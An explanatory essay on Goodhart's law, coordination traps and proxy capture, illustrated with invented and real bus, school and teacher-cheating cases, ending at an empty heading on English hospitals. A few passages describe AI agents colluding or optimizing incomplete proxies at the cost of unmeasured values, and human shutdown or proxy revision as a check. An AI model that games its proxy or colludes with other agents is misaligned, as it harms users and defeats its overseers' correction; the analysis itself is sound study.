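# Goodhart's Law, Moloch and Coordination Traps: How Institutions Come to Pursue Goals Nobody Holds, and What This Means for AI

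## Two ways an institution can produce what nobody in it wants

Goodhart's law, coordination traps and "Moloch" are three explanations for how an institution can keep producing results that almost nobody in it wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once people optimize for it. In a coordination trap, all the participants would abandon a bad outcome if they could do it together, but none of them would benefit from doing it alone. The blogger Scott Alexander uses "Moloch", a name taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for competition that destroys what the competitors value. Writers on artificial intelligence use all three ideas because developers train AI systems on measurable scores and compete with one another.

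An institution here is either a single organization, such as a hospital or a bus company, or a standing set of rules under which several organizations deal with one another, such as a system of public contracts. The goal is what the people involved want from the activity. They often cannot observe it directly, so they steer by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, collected pairs of goals and proxies from several fields. Science should produce true and relevant research, and its proxies are publication counts and journal rankings. Schools should give pupils knowledge and skills, and the proxy is a standardized test score. He listed a familiar complaint beside each pair, such as irreproducible results or teaching to the test. He was struck that the complaints persist even though people in these fields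 widely acknowledge them, and that many report having little freedom to act otherwise.

Two different faults can lie behind a complaint of this sort. An invented town with two bus companies is enough to show both.

### A bad measure needs no rival

At first, the town council pays one company, Harbour Buses, to run the bus service. The council's goal is for residents to get where they are going without long waits. It can't watch every stop, so it uses a proxy, the share of buses that reach the end of the line no more than five minutes late. Harbour's monthly bonus rises with that share. The bonus is an incentive, a reward or penalty that makes one course of action more attractive than another.

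One morning a bus is running eight minutes late with three stops to go before the terminus, and each stop takes about a minute. If the driver skips all three, the bus arrives five minutes late and counts as punctual. Suppose that the twenty passengers on board are all going to the terminus, that ten people are waiting at the skipped stops, and that the next bus comes fifteen minutes later. The passengers save three minutes each, or 60 in total, while the people waiting lose fifteen minutes each, or 150 in total. Overall, the residents lose 90 minutes even though the company's score rises.

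Skipping stops can make sense. If the next bus is two minutes behind, the ten people lose only twenty minutes between them while those on board save sixty, so a dispatcher who cared only about passengers would give the same order. The bonus is the same whether skipping helps passengers overall or hurts them. TriMet's *The bus train drove past me without stopping*, a help page from the transit agency of Portland, Oregon, tells riders that a very late bus may take on no passengers in order to make up time, and that another bus is often close behind. Dublin Inquirer's *The 39a bus from Ongar keeps skipping stops there* describes a worse experience on the edge of Dublin, where late buses left out a loop of eleven stops in the autumn of 2023 and passengers reported waits of twenty or thirty minutes. The chief executive of Dublin Bus defended the practice as a way to keep the whole network punctual,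 and said that the company would seldom pass stops that no other bus was going to serve. Nobody in the article mentions a bonus, so the case shows that buses skipped stops but not whether pay had anything to do with it.

Optimization is the search for whatever scores highest by a given standard, and people can search lazily or hard. Harbour's drivers might skip a stop now and then for a small bonus, but if the bonus decides whether the company makes a profit, managers have reason to search the whole operation for ways to save minutes. They may find that they don't need to skip any stops, because a timetable with enough spare time makes nearly every bus punctual. British operators seem to have done roughly this, according to the trade magazine routeone. Regulators there judge punctuality by a six-minute window, and operators padded their schedules to allow for the worst traffic, so on normal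 days buses stand waiting in the middle of the route.

Stop-skipping and padding are proxy problems, in which people follow a measure even when it no longer tracks the goal. They can occur in a company with no competitors, and they can occur at Harbour even if everyone there cares about passengers and the dispatcher lives at one of the skipped stops.

### Good measures and a bad result

Suppose a second company, Hill Buses, opens in the town and the council drops its bonus, so fares are both companies' only income. Each gives its drivers a forty-five-minute break and makes a profit of, say, 100 (in thousands of pounds a month). A company that cuts the break to twenty minutes can fit in extra runs, which take 30 in fares from the other company. The cut also costs it 10, which covers crashes, sick leave and the owners' unease about sending out tired drivers. These figures include everything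 the owners care about.

If Harbour alone cuts the break, it makes 120 and Hill makes 70. If Hill cuts it too, the passengers divide as before and both make 90. Each company therefore makes more by cutting, whether the other keeps the break (120 instead of 100) or cuts it (90 instead of 70). So both cut it, and each ends up with tired drivers and 90 instead of 100.

That outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own conduct while the others keep theirs the same. If Harbour's owners restored the long break out of decency, their profit would fall from 90 to 70. The equilibrium results from an externality, an effect of a decision on someone other than the person who makes it. Harbour's managers count the 10 that short breaks cost Harbour, but they have no reason to count Hill's loss of 30 or most of the danger to cyclists. This is a coordination problem,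 and its stable bad outcome is a coordination trap.

The two faults need different remedies. If Harbour and Hill merged, there would be no reason to keep breaks short, since a single owner would have no competitor to take passengers from. A legally enforceable agreement on breaks would have the same effect. Neither remedy would help the people at the skipped stops. For them, the council needs a better measure, perhaps how long passengers wait at each stop. But more accurate accounts at Harbour and Hill would leave the drivers as tired as before, because the accounts were already right.

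The same distinction appears in writing on AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that giving one AI agent the correct objective does not guarantee that the objective will be achieved, since other agents may resist that agent or subvert its goal. Better objectives for single agents therefore cannot by themselves solve problems among many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that act for different principals and together cause harm while each rationally pursues its own goals. The paper compares this to long-studied problems in human markets, such as tacit collusion and the tragedy of the commons.

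The label depends on whose goal is in question. Profit is a good measure for Harbour's owners but a poor one for the town, because it omits most of the risk to people in the street. A resident could fairly call the short breaks a proxy problem too, since the town lets profit decide how its buses run. The short breaks are also a coordination problem, because they leave the companies worse off by their own measure, at 90 instead of 100. The skipped stops did not leave Harbour worse off by its own measure, since they earned it a bonus.

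### Both faults at once

| | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| **The measure matches the goal** | No fault: the company does what the council hoped for. | Coordination problem: each company cuts drivers' rest because the other does, and both earn less. |
| **The measure departs from the goal** | Proxy problem: the company skips stops so that its buses count as punctual. | Both faults: the companies compete for a contract that rewards punctuality. Each skips stops and cuts rest, and a company that stopped doing so would lose the contract. |

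The rows of the table are the ends of a scale. Braganza draws goal and proxy as two directions with an angle between them, and uses the cosine of that angle to measure how much information the proxy carries about the goal. At 0° the cosine is 1, and all effort spent on the score also serves the goal. At 90° it is 0, and work done only for the score neither helps nor harms the goal. Beyond 90° it is negative, and work done only for the score harms the goal. Skipping stops is on the harmless side of 90° when another bus is two minutes behind, but on the harmful side when the next bus is fifteen minutes away.

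In the bottom right-hand cell, fixing one fault leaves the other in place. If the council finds a better measure of service, the companies stop skipping stops but still undercut each other at the drivers' expense. If the companies instead agree on proper breaks, they still skip stops.

London's buses nearly fit this cell. Transport for London (TfL) tenders each route to private operators, and since 2001 its contracts have tied bonuses and deductions to reliability. The London Assembly's *Driven to distraction* (2017), an inquiry by the city's elected scrutiny body, found no safety targets in those contracts. Operators told the inquiry that the bonuses were critical to making a profit. They also competed for routes, and the Assembly saw some evidence that they felt they had to make unrealistic and possibly unsafe cuts to win. Drivers could be at work for up to sixteen hours a day, with up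 to ten hours of driving, and delays could make even the legal minimum break impossible. The Assembly did not think that anyone involved wanted to make the drivers' job hard. TfL had a respectable reason for keeping safety out of the payments, which was to avoid any suggestion that safety could be traded against cost.

The bonuses improved reliability, but it is less clear whether they made the buses more dangerous. TfL pointed to police figures in which deaths and serious injuries from bus and coach collisions had fallen by 55 per cent in a decade, but data from hospitals and operators did not show so clear a trend. The Assembly relied mainly on testimony and on reasoning about the incentives to link the contracts to injuries. Seven years later, London Assembly's *Bus, tram and tube safety in London* (2024) criticized the same punctuality incentives and cited 2019 research in which one London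 bus driver in six reported having fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous year. TfL replied that it reviews schedules with the operators and allows a buffer for delays. In 2026 the mayor was promising regular schedule reviews and audits of drivers' hours, according to British Safety Council's *Mayor pledges 12 month safety overhaul after appalling bus driver report*.

Bus drivers in Santiago de Chile allow a cleaner comparison, because before 2007 some earned a fixed wage while others on similar routes were paid per passenger. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) found that under per-passenger pay, passengers waited 13 per cent less and buses had 67 per cent more accidents per kilometre. In a survey reported in an earlier version of the paper (2005), 63 per cent of the per-passenger drivers said that they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when the two were travelling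 together. But a fixed wage removes both the pay based on passenger numbers and the competition for passengers, so the comparison cannot show how many of the extra accidents came from a bad measure and how many from rivalry.

### What it means for an institution to have a goal of its own

People say that the system in such places "wants" punctuality no matter what else suffers, or that the institution pursues a goal its members do not hold. Such claims can mean at least three ordinary things, though they are puzzling if taken literally.

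One way is for the members to respond to incentives. Harbour's dispatcher wants to keep her job, and under the bonus, the way to keep it is to order drivers to skip stops. The company therefore behaves as if punctuality were its aim, though nobody there cares about punctuality for its own sake. If the council changes the bonus, she has a reason to change her orders the next day.

The statement can also describe an equilibrium. Both owners would like the long breaks back and would readily sign a binding agreement to restore them. Persuading either owner that long breaks are better would not change anything, because both already think so.

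An institution can also produce what nobody in it wants because the people who would have acted otherwise are gone. Suppose the town once had five bus companies, and the three with long breaks lost their routes. The managers of the remaining two may never have considered how long breaks should be; in their experience, short ones are normal. A manager who became convinced that drivers need rest would probably lose their routes too. This is selection, in which some members of a population survive or grow more than others, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Braganza includes it in his model of competition, where newcomers who inherit the winners' practices replace the losers.

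Each of these accounts explains an orderly, apparently purposeful result without a planner. The philosopher Robert Nozick borrowed Adam Smith's term "invisible hand" for such explanations, in which people produce a pattern that seems designed without having it in mind. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) distinguishes two mechanisms. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes its neighbours' surroundings, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. Nozick compares the result to a jigsaw puzzle, where the surrounding pieces fix each piece's shape and have their own shapes fixed in the same way. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit. Response to incentives is more a part of the first mechanism than a third mechanism, and where there is a contract, somebody designed the incentive. Nozick also noted that a pattern may be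 invisible to the people inside an institution but plain to those who set it up. In Harbour's case, the council planned the punctuality but not the skipped stops.

Nozick says explicitly that the patterns invisible-hand explanations account for need not be desirable. In Santiago, the competing drivers kept their buses more evenly spaced than the drivers on fixed wages did. They were helped by people who stood at the stops, noted when each bus arrived and sold the times to the next driver. Nobody was spacing the buses for the passengers' sake, but the rivalry led to shorter waits as well as aggressive driving.

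Nozick calls the opposite kind of account a hidden-hand explanation, in which events that look accidental or unrelated turn out to be somebody's design. Such explanations are sometimes true. A resident who sees exhausted drivers at both companies may be right to suspect that the owners have an agreement, but the drivers would be just as exhausted if the owners had never spoken.

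## Why a measure fails once it is optimized

Goodhart's law began as a remark about British monetary policy. Goodhart and Crockett had reported in 1970 that the quantity of money seemed to have a fairly stable relationship with output and prices, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. Goodhart called what followed troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). *A transactions demand for money*, a Bank of England article, describes how equations stopped accurately predicting how much money people would hold.

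Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, explains what prompted the remark. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown in statistical relationships, but the ones that central banks had picked as targets seemed to break down worst. He had meant the line as a joke and had only limited evidence for it. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an article in which he told an interviewer that he is better known for the line than for his academic work.

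The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). It states two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, for example, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

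The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularizing it.

Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without cheating because people behave differently under a new policy. Campbell's claim is a matter of degree and covers harm to the activity as well as to the indicator. Strathern's wording is all-or-nothing and covers only the measure. If every pupil in a class masters the syllabus and gets full marks, the exam no longer shows who knows more, but the pupils have learned what the school wanted them to learn. Whether a proxy still carries information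 is therefore separate from whether the outcome it stands for gets better or worse.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these failures by cause in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator (anyone who uses a measure to guide decisions) who cannot act on the goal directly and so accepts only options that score above a threshold on a proxy.

An imperfect measure is enough to produce the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only partly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best. Anyone who picks the highest score is selecting partly for the goal and partly for whatever else raised the score.

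In the extremal variant, optimization leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design speed and read too low above it, so people who rely on it will underestimate the worst storms. The measure may also have been a simplification from the start, like a straight line that fits a gentle curve well over a short stretch and badly over a long one. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as especially frightening because the measure can stop working with little or no warning.

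The causal variant arises when the regulator intervenes in the world instead of choosing among existing options. For example, covering a windy site with windmills slows the wind there, so the old readings no longer apply. This can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. A teacher who coaches general exam technique changes one cause of the correlation between scores on two tests, so each score predicts the other less well. A teacher who alters the grades removes the relationship between grades and learning entirely.

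The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. Harbour's skipped stops are another example, since the bonus gave the company a reason to raise its score in a way the council had not intended. Even without a reward, someone who knows which measure the regulator will use can prepare for it in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case most closely with Campbell's law.

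The variants often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, better statistics would not have stopped people from breeding cobras, and keeping the formula secret would not bring back the wind.

### What an ordinary error costs

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's Law to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which means adjusting each score for its likely error. A short calculation shows how both claims can be right.

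Let V be the goal, and suppose it follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance measures spread). Let the proxy be U = V + error, where the error is also normal, with mean 0 and variance s². The error is independent of V, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Because the variances of independent quantities add, the variance of U is 1 + s². The goal contributes 1/(1 + s²) of that total and the error contributes the rest. With normal distributions, any particular score divides on average in the same proportions. The expected goal value of an option that scores u is therefore

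E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²).

If s² is 1, the error varies as much as the goal does. An option that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2. The gap between score and value doubles, but so does the value. Applying Bayes' rule here halves every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the option with the highest score is still the best choice. If some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can change the ranking, because it shrinks the noisier scores more.

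The result does not require the goal and the error to be independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow them to be correlated. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then 1/(1 + s²) becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this number positive. Without that assumption it can be negative, and optimizing the proxy then does harm. This happens only when a + c, the covariance of the proxy with the goal, is negative, which means the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal before anyone optimized it.

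In the normal case, the correlation between proxy and goal still shrinks towards zero among the options with the very highest scores, because the scores bunch just above the threshold while the true values still vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that this happens extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is a fifth of the goal's, their rough formula suggests that the problem appears at about the four highest-scoring options in a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this form of the law benign. The measure becomes a poor one, as in Strathern's wording, but the goal keeps rising.

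### When a few errors are enormous

Under a normal distribution, huge errors are almost impossible. An error of more than eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times rarer than one of more than four. Heavy-tailed distributions make extreme values far more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly used power laws, in which doubling the size of an error divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed number, however large the error is. In one of their main examples, that number is only about 5.7.

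The goal in this example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The errors look negligible, with a standard deviation 1/256 of the goal's. As the threshold rises, the expected goal first climbs, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the same as for a random choice. Since no option is worth more than 1, an option that scores 5 must have an error of at least 4, and a good option is hardly more likely than a bad one to score that high.

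Among the options that pass, the worst can even have the highest average score. Suppose the threshold is 3. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and one worth 0 needs an error of at least 3. With this power law, errors that exceed a given amount do so by two-thirds of that amount on average, so passing options worth 1 score about 4.33 on average, while those worth 0 score 5.

This overshoot explains why the shape of the tail matters. With normal errors, an option that needs a bigger error overshoots by less, so a higher score still indicates a better option. With exponential errors, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's, options overshoot by the same amount however big an error they needed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case the correlation between score and value is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold. They call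 this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimization is useless but harmless, and call the power-law case strong because further optimization lowers the value.

They also give a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have heavy tails. Even if a proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99 across all options, keeping fewer than the top 14 per cent could be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

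A proxy can stay useful under heavy optimization if the goal has a heavy tail. When a few options are enormously valuable, a very high score may well come from a very high value. If the goal and the error both have power-law tails and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaches 1, so the proxy gets better as people optimize it. Even when the error has the heavier tail, optimization may not cause harm until selection is extreme. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appears only around the top one in four million options.

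As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting options with high scores cannot push the expected goal below its original average, because a more valuable option is never less likely to pass. This guarantee no longer holds if bad options have the most extreme errors. If an employer chooses by CV and the least able applicants exaggerate most, the best of ten CVs probably belongs to someone good, but the best of a million may well belong to a weak applicant who exaggerated wildly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

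Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed another case, in which the goal cannot go below 0 and the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Selection drives the expected goal to 0, and it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a lighter tail in this case confines the extreme errors more tightly to the worst options. Once the threshold is high, raising it tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 with one tail and by 1,000 with a lighter one. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors, as well as the weight of the tail.

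Their paper also redefines the terms, according to where the expected goal ends up under extreme optimization:

| Form of the law | Expected goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The goal has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
| **Benign** | Rises to its maximum, though the proxy stops ranking the top options | Goal and error are both normal |
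| **Weak** | Stays below its maximum | The error has a heavy tail, is independent of the goal, and the goal has a light tail |
| **Strong** | Falls to its minimum | The largest errors occur where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example, which they called strong, counts as weak under these definitions, because the goal falls back only to its average.

In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 versions of a rule for recommending content and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes would shift towards what they had already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. The simulated user was very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer the result as compelling evidence about real systems.

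### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also do damage when it contains no measurement error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and delegates to a machine that optimizes a proxy covering only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.

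Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The starting point and steps below are invented, but they obey this limit.

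| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| **Midway** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Later** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| **End** | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement are scarce and a small reduction in diversity produces a large improvement in them. By the last step, the machine gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points on the proxy. It doesn't stop earlier because it can still raise the proxy by lowering the attributes the proxy omits.

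Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will push total value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the machine uses. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given standard, which diminishing returns can ensure. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. In the table, no attribute can fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.14.

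The theorem does not show how closely a real situation fits these conditions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) states that neither this paper nor other formal work on Goodhart's law tried to identify which models would be informative about the law's most extreme form, in which optimization leads to human extinction.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is accurate except that it also rewards an intermediate step, at one-twentieth of the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more proxy reward on average by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

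Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two changes that remove the guarantee of harm. One is to require the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the machine must avoid disturbing a large and perhaps unknown set of things.

The other change is to let the person revise the proxy or switch the machine off at regular intervals. This is not enough alone, because the machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react, and in the worst case the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. The person also has to build each new proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. Value then rises at each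 stage until too many attributes are equally worth improving. In the table, that happens midway, when all four attributes stand at 5, and stopping there would keep the full 20. If the person keeps revising the proxy and the machine also leaves the omitted attributes alone, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

Suppose the town council tries ten bus timetables for a month each, measures waiting times at randomly chosen stops, and adopts the timetable with the shortest waits. The measurement errors are small and unrelated to how good a timetable is. Drivers don't know which stops the council is watching, so they cannot favour them. Fares and drivers' breaks stay the same, so no timetable can shorten waits by raising fares or cutting breaks. The chosen timetable will probably do a little worse next year than in its trial month, but it will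 still be the council's best choice.

The same measure would be riskier if a computer searched ten million timetables, because one of them might get an excellent score through a counting error. Announcing the stops in advance would let drivers serve those and neglect the others. If breaks could vary, the timetable with the shortest waits might leave drivers the least rest. But none of these changes is certain to cause harm. Even an extensive search is safe if the real differences between timetables are much larger than any likely error. The council can also leave breaks out of the measure if it checks them often enough to revise the measure before breaks shrink much.

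It is hard to know in advance whether a proxy meets these conditions. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that people can observe neither the goal nor the error directly, and a good record among ordinary options is weak evidence about extreme ones. They suggest combining several proxies for the same goal. The council could also survey passengers without tying any reward to the answers, and stop optimizing the counted waits if they kept getting shorter while passengers reported longer waits.

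## How institutions come to serve their measures

A council comparing bus timetables can drop a measure when it goes wrong. This is much harder once people's pay and jobs depend on the measure. Proxy capture is the state in which an institution's decisions follow its proxy even where its members know that the proxy departs from the goal. An institution can reach this state through steps that each seem reasonable.

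The process usually starts when the people who pay for an institution cannot easily judge its work and ask for figures, as taxpayers and parents do with hospitals and schools. In 2001, for example, the Department of Health in England began publishing star ratings for public health care organizations. Each rating condensed about 50 kinds of targets into a score from zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

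Somebody then attaches consequences to the figures. English health care managers with poor ratings faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives examples from American schools. Teachers in California could earn bonuses of up to $25,000 if their school's test scores rose sharply, and in other states whole school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results.

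People now lose out by doing work that nobody counts, so they spend less time on it and more on whatever raises the score. They also take more care over how they record their results. They may hold back too, because officials often base next year's target on this year's result. Soviet factory managers, who worked under production targets for some sixty years, learned to exceed the plan only slightly.

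Finally, the people who score well may come to run the institution. They owe their promotion to the measure, so they have little reason to doubt it, and they may choose their successors by it. This last step has the least evidence behind it, and neither of the following arguments for it rests on data about who won promotion. Bevan and Hood expected honest managers to learn that honesty put them at a disadvantage and to start gaming their targets too. They compared this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a harsher version in American schools. An honest teacher who takes over a class with falsified scores seems to make the class worse, and can lose her job for it.

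### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had trouble explaining why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure and reward output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation for jobs that involve more than one task. In these jobs, a bonus can make people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their attention among the tasks.

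One of their examples is a dispute over whether to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills on the test.

A calculation with invented figures shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours a week to divide between drilling her class for the test and leading discussions, and each hour of drill adds one point to the class's score. She likes variety, so the first hour of either activity is worth £39 to her in satisfaction, and each further hour of it is worth £1 less, until the fortieth is worth nothing.

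On a fixed salary she spends 20 hours on each, because the last hour of drill and the last hour of discussion are then worth the same to her. Now the school offers a bonus of b pounds per point. She moves hours from discussion to drill until the last hour of each is again worth the same, counting the bonus. If d is the number of hours she drills, this happens when

40 − d + b = 40 − (40 − d),

which gives d = 20 + b/2. That leaves 20 − b/2 hours for discussion.

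Suppose also that pupils get more out of each activity the more they do of the other, so that the value of a week's teaching is the hours of drill multiplied by the hours of discussion.

| Bonus per point | Hours of drill (points gained) | Hours of discussion | Value of the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **£0** | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| **£10** | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| **£20** | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| **£40** | 40 | 0 | 0 |

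The test score doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the value of the teaching falls to zero. A school board that saw only the scores would think the bonus was a success and might well raise the bonus.

The table leaves out the usual reason for paying a bonus, which is to get people to do more. If the £10 bonus also persuaded the teacher to work two extra hours, she would drill for 26 hours and lead discussions for 16, and the value would be 416, which is higher than with no bonus. With the £20 bonus, two extra hours would raise the value only to 341, which is still lower than with no bonus, so a weak incentive can help even when a stronger one would do harm.

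In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main version, the worker has no preference between the tasks and cares only about how much she works in total. For a fixed wage, she will willingly work up to a certain number of hours and divide them however her employer asks. She will do some of both tasks only if an hour of each pays the same. Nobody can measure the discussions and pay her for them, so drill must earn her nothing extra either. Even a £1 bonus for drill would make her drop the discussions, and a larger one would only make her do more drill.

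Holmström and Milgrom prove that if an essential part of a job goes unmeasured, the best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage. The proof concerns a builder who renovates a house. Anyone can check whether he finishes on time, but his courtesy and attention to detail are hard to measure. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind an uncertain income, although dislike of risk was the standard reason for not relying on bonuses.

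The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that people on a fixed wage will willingly do some of the unmeasured task. If they wouldn't, removing the bonus would not get them to do it. The second is that the tasks compete for the same attention. If work on one makes the other easier, as when children who read fluently are also easier to lead in a discussion, the best bonus for the measured task is larger.

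Fast-food chains seem to follow the same logic. A franchisee, who runs a restaurant as his own business, pays the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest. The manager of an identical chain-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large bonus could encourage the manager to raise this year's sales by running down a restaurant he doesn't own, whereas a franchisee who did this would damage his own property. The pattern fits the model, but other explanations are possible.

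### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

People can also raise a score without doing more of the work. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators on standardized tests occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They studied grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, using each pupil's answer to every question and scores from the years before and after.

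Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. When somebody alters a class's answer sheets, its scores jump in one year and then stall or fall, because the pupils have learned nothing that would help them on the next test. The sheets may also contain strange patterns, such as a run of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear by chance, and in most of the data the two had little to do with each other. But among the classrooms with the strangest answers, the share with large swings in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating, which came to between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classrooms a year, depending on where they set the cutoffs.

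The true figure is probably higher. When they tested their method by changing six wrong answers to right ones for half a class, they detected fewer than 60 per cent of the cases. When they simulated an excellent teacher who raised scores by the same amount, they wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent.

In spring 2002, the school district retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classrooms in advance, so the retest gave them an unusual chance to check their results.

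| Classrooms | Gain in reading, 2001 to first 2002 test | Change from first test to retest |
|---|---|---|
| **Most likely to have cheated** | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| **Weak teaching, suspected of cheating** | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| **Good teaching, not suspected** | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| **Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together)** | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The average reading gain across the city was 14.3. The classrooms under most suspicion had gained twice that but lost all of the excess on the retest, while the classrooms with good teachers kept their large gains.

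Teachers of low-scoring classes became more likely to cheat when low scores began to carry penalties. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in some grades who failed to meet minimum standards. In classrooms one standard deviation below the average, one of these policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Classrooms one standard deviation above the average, where either policy was unlikely to lead to penalties, showed no significant change. During those years the district never carried out its threat to close and restaff an elementary school, and holding pupils back did not directly affect teachers' pay.

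Cheating was also about 50 per cent more likely where teachers supervised their own pupils' tests. Cheating teachers were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. This difference looks like a response to pressure, since a teacher who simply wanted high scores would have no reason to treat those pupils differently.

The study does not settle whether the policies were worthwhile. Several studies that Jacob and Levitt cite suggest that holding schools accountable for test scores can raise achievement, and most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating.

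### Shorter waits and false figures in English hospitals

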